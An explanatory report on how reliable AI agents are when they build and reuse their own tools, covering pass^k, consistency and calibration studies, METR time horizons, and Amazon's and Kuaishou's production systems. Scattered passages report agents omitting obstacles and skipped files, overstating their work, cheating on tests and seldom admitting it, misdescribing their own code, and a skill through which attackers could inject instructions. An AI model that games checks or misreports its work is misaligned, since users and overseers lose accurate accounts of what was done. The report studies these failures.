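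Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were and explained in detail mechanisms that did very little. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They left out facts a reader would need to judge them, so a person had to check the work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made a similar omission. It based its method on part of the human method, which it had probably learned about in training, and didn't say so.

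OpenAI found a related problem in the models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models knew about these obstacles, according to OpenAI's safety report on them (the system card), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

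In the sales job, the equivalent would be a password-protected export. The agent can't open it, adds up the other 39 files and presents the totals as if they covered all 40 months. The tool worked correctly on every file it received, so no test of the tool would find the problem.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. A user could also ask for a list of every file the agent skipped and every workaround it used. But an agent can report only what it has noticed, so if it never realised it had lost the refunds, it can't mention them. Asking the agent how confident it is also has limits, which the next section covers.

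Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests of five leading models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five took banned shortcuts, and when the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It used another language model to search the records of each run for cheating, and it treats the rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

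Agents can also misdescribe their own code. When peralice re-examined runs in which Fable 5.2 had seemed honest, its messages gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Users could catch this by comparing the message with the code, but most won't.

Having the program itself print the important facts is safer. For the sales job, a few extra lines of code could print how many files were found, how many were loaded, and how many amounts were in a file but missing from the table. The user should see this output directly, because the agent might leave it out of a summary. For the March file, the output would show that one of three amounts was missing, and the user could ask which one.

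## Why does an agent that can do a task not do it every time?

Suppose the user runs the sales job five times from the start. The agent might handle the bracketed refunds correctly in four runs and lose them in the fifth. The agent can do the job, but a user who runs it only once can't tell whether that run lost the refunds.

Two measures separate these things. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for that task

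$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

A benchmark averages these over all its tasks, and the averages can differ a lot between agents that look equally good. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one run per task | 80% | 80% |
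| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 32.8% | 80% |

Agent A is better if the user can recognise a correct result, because they can keep trying until they get one. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, but the user with the sales exports can't, because all five sets of totals look plausible. That user could take the most common answer, which for agent A would be right at least 94% of the time, but they would have to pay for five runs. Extra runs don't help with agent B, but once the user has learned which tasks it fails, they can give those to someone else and rely on it for the rest.

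### Why the runs differ

A language model writes its output one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable piece.

Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used that setting for every model that allowed it, and they list several remaining sources of variation. One is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001, but it gets 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. The order of the sums inside a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, so rounding can change which of two nearly equal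 probabilities is larger.

One different word rarely matters in itself, but an agent works in a loop, so an early choice affects what it sees next. In the sales job, the agent begins by printing the top rows of a few files. Suppose only three of the 40 exports have a bracketed refund in their top rows, and the agent picks three files at random. It will see a bracketed refund in about 21% of runs. In those runs it will probably write a function that handles brackets, and in most of the others it won't, even though the model is equally able to write the function every time.

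### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, borrowed their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | How the study measured it | What a failure could look like in the sales job |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions and the cost | Different totals on Monday and Tuesday from the same files |
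| Robustness | Made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each request in five ways | Refunds disappear when the user asks for "sales after refunds" instead of "net revenue" |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | The agent is 95% confident in the wrong totals |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade their severity | The agent overwrites the original exports |

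The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The GAIA agents could run code, but the study did not examine any tools they wrote.

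To score outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeeded on a task, $p$, and give the task a score of

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The agent's overall score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. With the true success rates, agent A scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ and agent B scores 1.

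An early version of the study used a formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five rated no higher for consistency than three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard, describes the correction. The new formula is much better, but it gives somewhat inflated scores with only five runs. Agent A would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2.

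Here are five of the 15 agents on the leaderboard, in order of overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
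| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The third-place agent is the most accurate of the 15, with the same accuracy as agents A and B. Its consistency of 0.85 is much closer to B's 1 than to the 0.49 we would expect from A, so it mostly fails on the same tasks each time. A task loses 0.64 points of consistency if one result in five differs from the rest, and 0.96 points if the results split three to two. For the average to be 0.85, between about 16% and 23% of the tasks must have had mixed results.

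The agent in last place has a consistency score nearly as high, 0.80, because it fails consistently. Consistency is therefore worth little on its own. For example, a version of `load_export()` that loses the refunds every time would get a perfect score.

The study also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. That is plausible, and agents did tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. But a small model that fails most tasks also scores well on outcome consistency, because its result rarely changes, so the measure itself may explain some of the small models' advantage.

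Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but rewording the request caused more trouble. The robustness score is accuracy after rewording divided by accuracy before, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the leaderboard. The top-ranked agent scored 0.84, which means its accuracy would fall from about 75% to about 63%. Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because τ-bench gives the agent only a few sensible actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a different web search.

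Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

An agent that did the worst possible thing in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The size of the overall gap depends partly on the scale, because several parts of the reliability score were already near 1 for weak models and had little room to improve. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, the failure rate falls from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability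 falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, which is a smaller but not trivial improvement.

### What an agent's confidence is worth

A user could live with an unreliable agent if it warned them whenever it was likely to be wrong. To test whether agents could do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

Such ratings are well calibrated if they match how often the agent is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. They discriminate well if the agent is more confident about its correct answers than about its wrong ones. An agent that rated every answer at 80% and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

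Calibration has clearly improved in newer models, especially Claude models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. The study measures discrimination by pairing successes with failures and calculating how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about 0.5. The highest score on the leaderboard is 0.75, but the most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its stated confidence is almost no help in finding its mistakes.

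The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It uses the gap on each task between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). In the study, the score is 1 minus the average of the squared gaps, so a higher score is better.

The most accurate agent scored 0.81. If it had given its average success rate, 80%, for every task, it would have scored 0.84 (an average squared error of $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$). Only three of the 15 agents scored better than they would have by doing this. The comparison is a little harsh, since an agent doesn't know its average in advance. But a user who has kept records could use that average, and for most of these agents it would be a better guide than asking the agent.

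We have even less reason to expect a warning in the sales job. The study's prompt lists three things for the agent to consider: whether it met errors, whether the task was clear and how reliable its information was. An agent that loses the refunds sees no errors, so the first of these gives it no reason for doubt.

### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs separate attention because current agents are far from perfect. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

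For a given average success rate, pass^5 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, as agent A is, and highest when it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest, as agent B does.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 95% | 0.81 |
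| 99% | 95.1% | 99% | 0.96 |

Two agents with the same 80% accuracy can differ enormously in how likely they are to succeed on every run. At 99% accuracy, the difference hardly matters over five runs, but over 100 runs the chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. Even a very accurate agent therefore needs separate reliability tests if it will do the same job thousands of times.

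The reply about harder benchmarks seems weaker to me than the rest, or at least less relevant to someone whose task stays the same. The sales exports don't get harder each year. If new models get routine work like this right 99.9% of the time, the user won't care that they are inconsistent on harder tasks. But the models have to be that accurate on the user's own files and wording, which a benchmark score can't guarantee.

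How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether anyone checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a good assistant for someone who reviews everything, but Rabanser and colleagues consider the same agent unacceptable if it works alone.

The researchers acknowledge that the study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, relies on a language model to judge safety, and involves subjective choices about what to measure and how to combine the measurements. Using a temperature of zero may also make some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that their GAIA agent had failed every task with an Excel workbook because of a missing import. They also found that the agent could reach the correct answers, including through online copies of the benchmark. They fixed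 both problems, which show how easily a fault in the software around a model can change how reliable the model appears.

### Longer tasks and real work

The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those in the Princeton study and can do much longer jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. More than half of these tasks still needed a person or were never finished.

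Success also varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

A single success rate such as 46% doesn't show how much a second attempt would help. If every task had a 46% chance of success, like agent A's tasks, two attempts would raise the share of tasks solved to 71%. If the agents always failed on the same 54% of tasks, the share would stay at 46%. Success rates differ between types of work, which suggests that the actual figure would be somewhere in between.

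METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. In METR's data, GPT-5, an older model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its pass@5 would be 66% and its pass^5 would be 34%.

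The horizon gets much shorter if the user wants more reliable results. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. If the model simply had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, the 80% horizon would be

$$137 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 44 \text{ minutes}$$

The real figure is lower, so GPT-5 failed on some short tasks for reasons other than their length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together.

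Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the rate of improvement.

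METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's best-known time horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, so this probably doesn't mean that the models finish such tasks dependably.

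These trends give some support to the view that more capable agents are also more reliable. To finish a week of work, an agent has to get many smaller steps right or notice when one has gone wrong. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Newer models therefore almost certainly succeed more consistently on tasks of a fixed length with a clear check.

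Agents do worse on work without a clear check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. Based on METR's results and an index of model capabilities, Naam puts the leading 80% horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The ratio was 33 when Naam compared the same models on both sides.

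Many failures on short tasks must come from something other than task length, such as unclear requests or missing access. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an agent that completed 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete about 4% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks around that length. Some of the tasks may even have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could complete more than 80% of them.

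METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, since they come with full instructions and software can score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

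The sales job falls between these cases, since someone could check the arithmetic but the request leaves several choices open.

### New code for each file, or one tool?

An agent may do the same thing differently each time. Having it write a tool once and reuse it removes one source of variation, but a mistake in the tool can then affect every use.

Suppose an agent has to process 100 sales exports. It could write new code for each file, with an independent 2% chance of getting the code wrong each time. Or it could write one tool for all 100 files, with a 2% chance that the tool is wrong on every file.

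| | New code for each file | One tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong files | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that every file is right | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of at least one wrong file | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |

The expected number of errors is the same, but the risks differ greatly. The tool is far better if each file becomes a separate customer report and every report has to be right, but new code may be safer if the user only wants an overall total. Suppose each export contains sales of 100,000 and refunds of 7,000, and an error means losing the refunds. Two wrong files would make the total about 0.15% too high, which few people would care about, while a faulty tool would make it 7.5% too high.

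The tool is also much easier to check. If it is wrong on every file, checking any one file by hand will reveal the problem. If the agent instead writes new code for each of 100 files and gets two wrong, checking ten at random has only a 19% chance of finding a wrong one. Someone can also review a single tool line by line, which nobody is likely to do for 100 separate scripts.

Neither column is quite realistic. A tool such as `load_export()` is usually wrong on some kinds of file and right on others, so checking it on one Excel workbook would not reveal that it mishandles the bracketed refunds in the text files. Errors in new code are also rarely independent when the same model writes all of it. A habit such as using `errors="coerce"` could lose the refunds with either method, and with new code the user would have up to 100 scripts to fix instead of one.

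A fixed tool also makes only its own part of the job consistent. The agent still has to decide when to call it, what to pass to it and how to describe the result. All of these can vary from run to run, so the benefit in a working system (covered in the next section) could be smaller than the table suggests. Saving the tool does stop the agent from rewriting it each month. If the agent writes a new loader every month with a 2% chance of a mistake each time, the chance of a full year without one is 78%. If it writes the loader once and saves it, and the files keep the same format, the chance is 98%.

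## What happens when self-built tools are used in a working system?

Amazon uses an AI agent to deal with alarms from warehouse docks, where robots and conveyor belts sort packages for loading. A robot might stand idle because of a blockage further up the line, or make errors because of a faulty camera. The agent has to find the cause quickly, since a fault can spread across the dock within minutes. It also has to be right, because an expensive response to the wrong cause is hard to reverse.

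A main agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision steps and 19 possible actions, ranging from rerouting packages to changing staff numbers. Each decision step involves answering a question from live data, such as whether a robot's error rate is above a threshold. The main agent hands each step to a second agent, which used to write new code every time. The way to query the data hardly changed, so the second agent kept rewriting nearly the same code. An alarm involves three to ten steps, and the hardest ones took more than 100 calls to the model.

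*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Amazon replaced most of this work with one self-built tool for each decision step.

### Building a tool for each step

Amazon builds the tools in advance, using a pipeline with three stages:

1. An agent works through three past cases of the step and writes code to query the data. The pipeline records the code, the data it returned and whether the agent's answer was right. Kujanpää and colleagues call this record a trace.
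2. A language model, GLM-4.7, reads the procedure and the traces and writes a tool. The tool returns true, false or "no data", along with the measured value, the threshold and an explanation.
3. The pipeline tests the tool on 100 to 200 labelled cases. If any fail, GLM-4.7 writes a short diagnosis and then a new version, for up to three rounds. The pipeline keeps the version that passes the most cases.

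The researchers then ran each tool on held-out cases. The table shows how often the pipeline produced a tool that got all of them right, for each model that wrote the tools.

| Version of the pipeline | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | 75.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| With traces | 84.9% | 83.4% | 71.6% | 60.4% |
| With repair | 89.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 58.7% |
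| With both | 94.5% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 65.8% |

The paper calls this measure pass@1, which is an unusual use of the term. One attempt is a full run of the pipeline, and it succeeds only if the tool gets all its held-out cases right (182 on average). This standard is so strict that a tool with a 0.5% chance of error on each case would meet it only about 40% of the time ($0.995^{182} \approx 0.40$).

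Across 30 runs with GLM-4.7, 38 of the 44 steps got a perfect tool every time. Most of the failures came from three steps, where the faulty tools missed only one to three of about 200 cases, so a score of 94.5% doesn't mean that 5.5% of the answers were wrong. Of the tools that Amazon deployed, 42 are perfect.

These results are far better than those in *Beyond Task Completion*, where nearly every tool failed all its hidden tests. The model there was smaller, but it also had much less help than Amazon's pipeline provides through a detailed procedure, real data and tests with known answers.

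The traces helped by showing details that the procedure left out. At one step, the right answer is "true" when there are no violations, but models kept adding a condition that required at least one. Once a trace showed the resulting answer marked as wrong, the model dropped the condition. Qwen3 235B gained little or nothing from the traces, partly because it drew wrong conclusions from them about the data format.

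### Gaps in the procedure

Four of the 44 steps caused almost all the remaining failures. Three had unusual inputs, such as a negative denominator, that neither the procedure nor the labelled cases covered. The fourth had an ambiguous rule about which period to average over.

Kujanpää and colleagues tried to fix these problems in separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6, which also started at 94.5%. Adding labelled cases for the unusual inputs raised the score to 96.6%, and clarifying the procedure raised it to 99.9%. Amazon has not deployed these versions, but the results suggest that the pipeline was failing mostly because nobody had specified the right answer, as with the blank territories in the sales job.

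At the ambiguous step, the repairs made the tool worse. The agent may cut staff only if a collector belt has been empty enough, on average, over the latest five minutes. The first version of the tool calculated this average but left out any reading exactly at the start of the period, and it failed six tests. By the second round of repair, the model had switched to a ten-minute average. This version failed fewer tests but no longer followed the procedure.

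Suppose the belt was 20% full for five minutes and then 60% full for the next five. The average should be 60%, but the repaired tool would calculate 40%. If the limit were 50%, it would wrongly allow the staff cut.

Experts explained the logic of each step, and the researchers labelled the cases by writing code that applied this logic to past records. They therefore already had code that answered every step, although it could not run on the live data.

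The pipeline can work with far fewer labels. With five labelled cases per step, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 91.8%. A version with no labels, which relied on votes among ten candidate tools and checks by other models, reached 91.6%. This suggests that the user in the sales job, who has no correct totals, might still get a good tool by writing down exactly how to treat refunds, blank territories and repeated months.

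### Faster answers and fewer errors

The table compares agents that wrote new code with agents that called the tools. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual times, so the paper sets the time without tools to 100.

| Measure | Model running the agent | New code | Tools | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Qwen3 32B | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1,500 past alarms |
| Errors | GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1,500 past alarms |
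| Median time per alarm | Qwen3 32B | 100 | 58 | Production |
| Time that 99% of alarms stay within | Qwen3 32B | 100 | 59 | Production |

The errors fell from about 42 alarms to 27 with Qwen3 32B and from about 26 to 11 with GLM-4.5-Air. Both improvements are statistically significant, but they come from replaying past alarms, and the paper gives no error rate for live ones.

In cases where the two methods disagreed, Kujanpää and colleagues found that the agent that wrote new code sometimes used a similar but wrong metric, or combined figures when the procedure required checking each item separately. At other times it got the right answer but reported it wrongly to the main agent. Amazon's tools, unlike the fixed tool in the previous section's calculation, made fewer errors on average than new code, probably because the pipeline had tested them before anyone relied on them.

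Since a tool's answer is short, the main agent can also call the tool without going through the second agent. In an offline test with GLM-4.5-Air, this cut the median time by a further 62% and left accuracy about the same.

The tools probably recouped their cost quickly. Building the whole set took about 800,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In production, the tools cut the agent's output by about 8,800 tokens per alarm, so they made up for that after roughly 91 alarms. GLM-4.7, which built the tools, is larger than the model running the agent, but even if its tokens cost ten times as much, the tools would break even after about 910 alarms. Amazon's agent has used them on more than 5,000. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which may well have cost more than the tokens.

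Mak and colleagues tested agents that built their tools during office tasks. The average time per task rose with both models on both benchmarks. With GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, it rose from 2.4 to 6.6 minutes.

### What happens when a tool fails

If one of Amazon's tools crashes or is unavailable, the second agent writes new code for that step, while the other steps keep their tools. An agent trained only with tools might lose this ability, so Amazon removed some or all of the tools from the training examples. With every tool switched off, the Qwen3 32B agent was right on 96.9% of the past alarms, about the same as the 97.2% for an agent that had never had tools.

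This fallback doesn't help when a tool returns a wrong answer without crashing. To find those errors, Amazon logs the version, inputs and outputs of every call, and a monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches. The tools and their logs have exposed three problems in the data:

- **A changed format.** One data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. If a tool checks whether such a figure is above 50, it will start returning "false" every time. The monitoring agent noticed the change in the values.
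- **A different meaning.** The procedure referred to events that were still active, but the data source counted all events so far. The tool passed its offline tests, and the monitoring agent noticed in production that it was returning "true" too often.
- **A different data type.** One field had different types in the test system and the live one. Newly written code had adapted to this without anyone noticing, whereas the tool crashed the same way each time, which made the cause easy to find.

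A finance team could do something similar with `load_export()` by recording the share of amounts it returns as missing each month. If the sales software started putting refunds in brackets, the team would see a sudden rise. The check would miss the problem if refunds had been in brackets from the start, because the share would not have changed.

Amazon corrects a tool by running the pipeline again. The new version goes live only after it passes the held-out cases and a person reviews it. Amazon can go back to an old version just by changing settings, but hasn't needed to.

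Amazon also tests each new version of the whole agent in shadow before using it. The new version processes live alarms alongside the current one but can't act on them, and people review the cases where the two disagree. This is a good way to find unexpected changes, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

A stricter safeguard is to refuse to build a tool when the right behaviour is unclear. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) tested this on simulated apps with a system that turns records of an agent's past work into a fixed workflow. The system refused to build one workflow because it was unclear from the records how to carry out an irreversible step. Another workflow, for requesting money through Venmo, passed 15 of 21 checks. The other six needed a branch that never appeared in the records, and in those cases the workflow escalated the task instead of acting.

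### How far Amazon's results apply

The study is good evidence that self-built tools can work in production, but it comes from one company's own researchers and covers one application. The procedure also suits self-built tools unusually well, because it divides the work into small questions with clear answers, and only the thresholds in those questions change between warehouses.

The paper doesn't compare the tools with ones written by engineers. Hand-written tools would have been a realistic alternative, since the researchers had already programmed the logic of all 44 steps to create the labels. They expect their pipeline's main advantage to be easier maintenance, because an engineer would have to update hand-written tools whenever the data changed. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it.

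Most importantly for the sales job, Amazon's agent doesn't build tools while handling an alarm. `load_export()` was built without a written procedure, labelled cases or human review. The results support building and testing tools in advance for work that comes up often, but give little reason to trust a tool that an agent has just written.

Other systems also prepare tools in advance. *StepFly* (2025) extracts database queries from troubleshooting guides before an incident happens. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which workflows built from an agent's past runs solved new tasks of the same kind at a small fraction of the agent's cost. Ordinary code could handle everything in one group of tasks, but the other groups still needed a model to make a few decisions.

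### A system that changes every day

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has used agent-written "skills" to look after its shopping search engine for over six months. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes each skill as a list of data to fetch plus instructions for analysing it, which is more limited than a program like `load_export()`. But the agent writes a new skill when it gets its first alert from an unfamiliar part of the system, which is closer to building a tool mid-task.

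The system checks a new skill by running its queries and confirming that they return the expected fields. A skill that returns the wrong data in those fields would still pass. In 82 of 104 past events, the new skills led to the right diagnosis on the first attempt, compared with 67 for fixed skills written by people. With five attempts, at least one was right in 98 events, but an engineer dealing with a live alert wouldn't know which of the five to believe.

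In production, alerts fell by 75% and the average time to fix a problem fell by more than half. Engineers confirmed 80% of the agent's diagnoses. These are the company's own figures. The first two compare the months after the launch with the month before it, so other changes to the search engine could explain part of the improvement.

In a 13-day experiment on live alerts, Kuaishou stopped the system from learning from engineers' corrections, and its accuracy fell from about 75% to 32%. When the system kept learning from corrections, its accuracy stayed above 80%. Kuaishou had switched off updates to both the skills and a separate store of knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from outdated skills.

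Kuaishou releases dozens of software updates a day. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to new kinds of alert that the old skills didn't cover. Amazon's procedure changes much less. A tool that passes its tests today could therefore keep working for months at one company and be out of date within two weeks at another.

### Flaws that stored tools pass on

A stored tool can also have a security flaw that ordinary use never reveals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in the laboratory with 25 pairs of tasks in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one pair, the agent first builds a tool that unpacks an archive, a single file containing many others. A tool that doesn't check file paths works on normal archives, but the archive in the second task may contain a file with a path such as `../etc/passwd`, which could place it outside the chosen folder and overwrite something important.

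Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In 34.5% of cases the stored tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to find personal details in customer data, such as names and phone numbers, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify a patient.

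*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the test with 11 models, most of them newer, and the unsafe rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Reminding the agents that their own tools might be unsafe lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 16%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 40% and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%. Each model was tested on 25 cases, so Kimi K2's rise amounts to three cases and could be chance.

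Both studies used a language model to judge safety and chose tasks with known traps, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. It is also unclear whether reuse itself caused the unsafe results, since new code might have had the same flaws. The newer study reports a rate of zero for agents without stored tools, but that rate was necessarily zero because the study counted only unsafe results that came from reusing a stored tool.

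Ordinary mistakes can persist too. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents work through 20 series of similar office tasks and save what they learned as skills (written instructions that can include scripts). Saving skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 62.7% to 71.1%, but lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's from 52.4% to 46.4%. Once an agent had saved a wrong skill, it often repeated the mistake in later tasks. Most models could write skills, but they differed more in whether they could repair a bad one.

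An agent can revise a skill repeatedly without fixing it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that kept revising its skill for one task in GIMP, an image editor, and still succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds. In the same experiment, 43.3% of the skills the agent looked up came from a different task, so a bad skill could easily affect work it wasn't written for.

Field studies show that skills shared online often have defects, although people wrote many of these skills. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, found at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 public skills. That figure includes departures from the recommended format, so it doesn't measure how many skills give wrong results. Skills marked as AI-written had more safety problems and were harder to use elsewhere.

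*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that a scan of 31,132 public skills found possible security weaknesses in 26.1% of them. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a weakness as skills with only instructions. Of the 1,218 skills sampled in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), 156 relied on other software without specifying a version, so an update to that software could change what the skill did.

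Most of these weaknesses can arise without bad intentions. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) found no sign of malice in the skills whose flaws it confirmed. One skill included instructions for the agent to treat a user's report of a software issue as the specification for a new feature, and to work without asking for approval. This saves time when reports are honest, but it also lets an attacker give the agent instructions by filing a report.

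Fixing such weaknesses seems to be hard. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 876 edits that developers made to improve the security of their skills. One security scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%. A second scanner found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but the developers had few other ways to tell whether an edit had worked, since only 35.2% of the skills in the wider study included steps for checking results.

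Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a new tool before storing it and having a language model check it again before each reuse in a new setting. They haven't tested either check. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a cloud-support system that takes a simpler precaution and doesn't allow scripts in skills. The agent uses only tools that have already been verified, and a support engineer reviews each reply before it goes to the customer. This avoids flaws in agent-written code but gives up the speed that Amazon gained from having agents write the tools.
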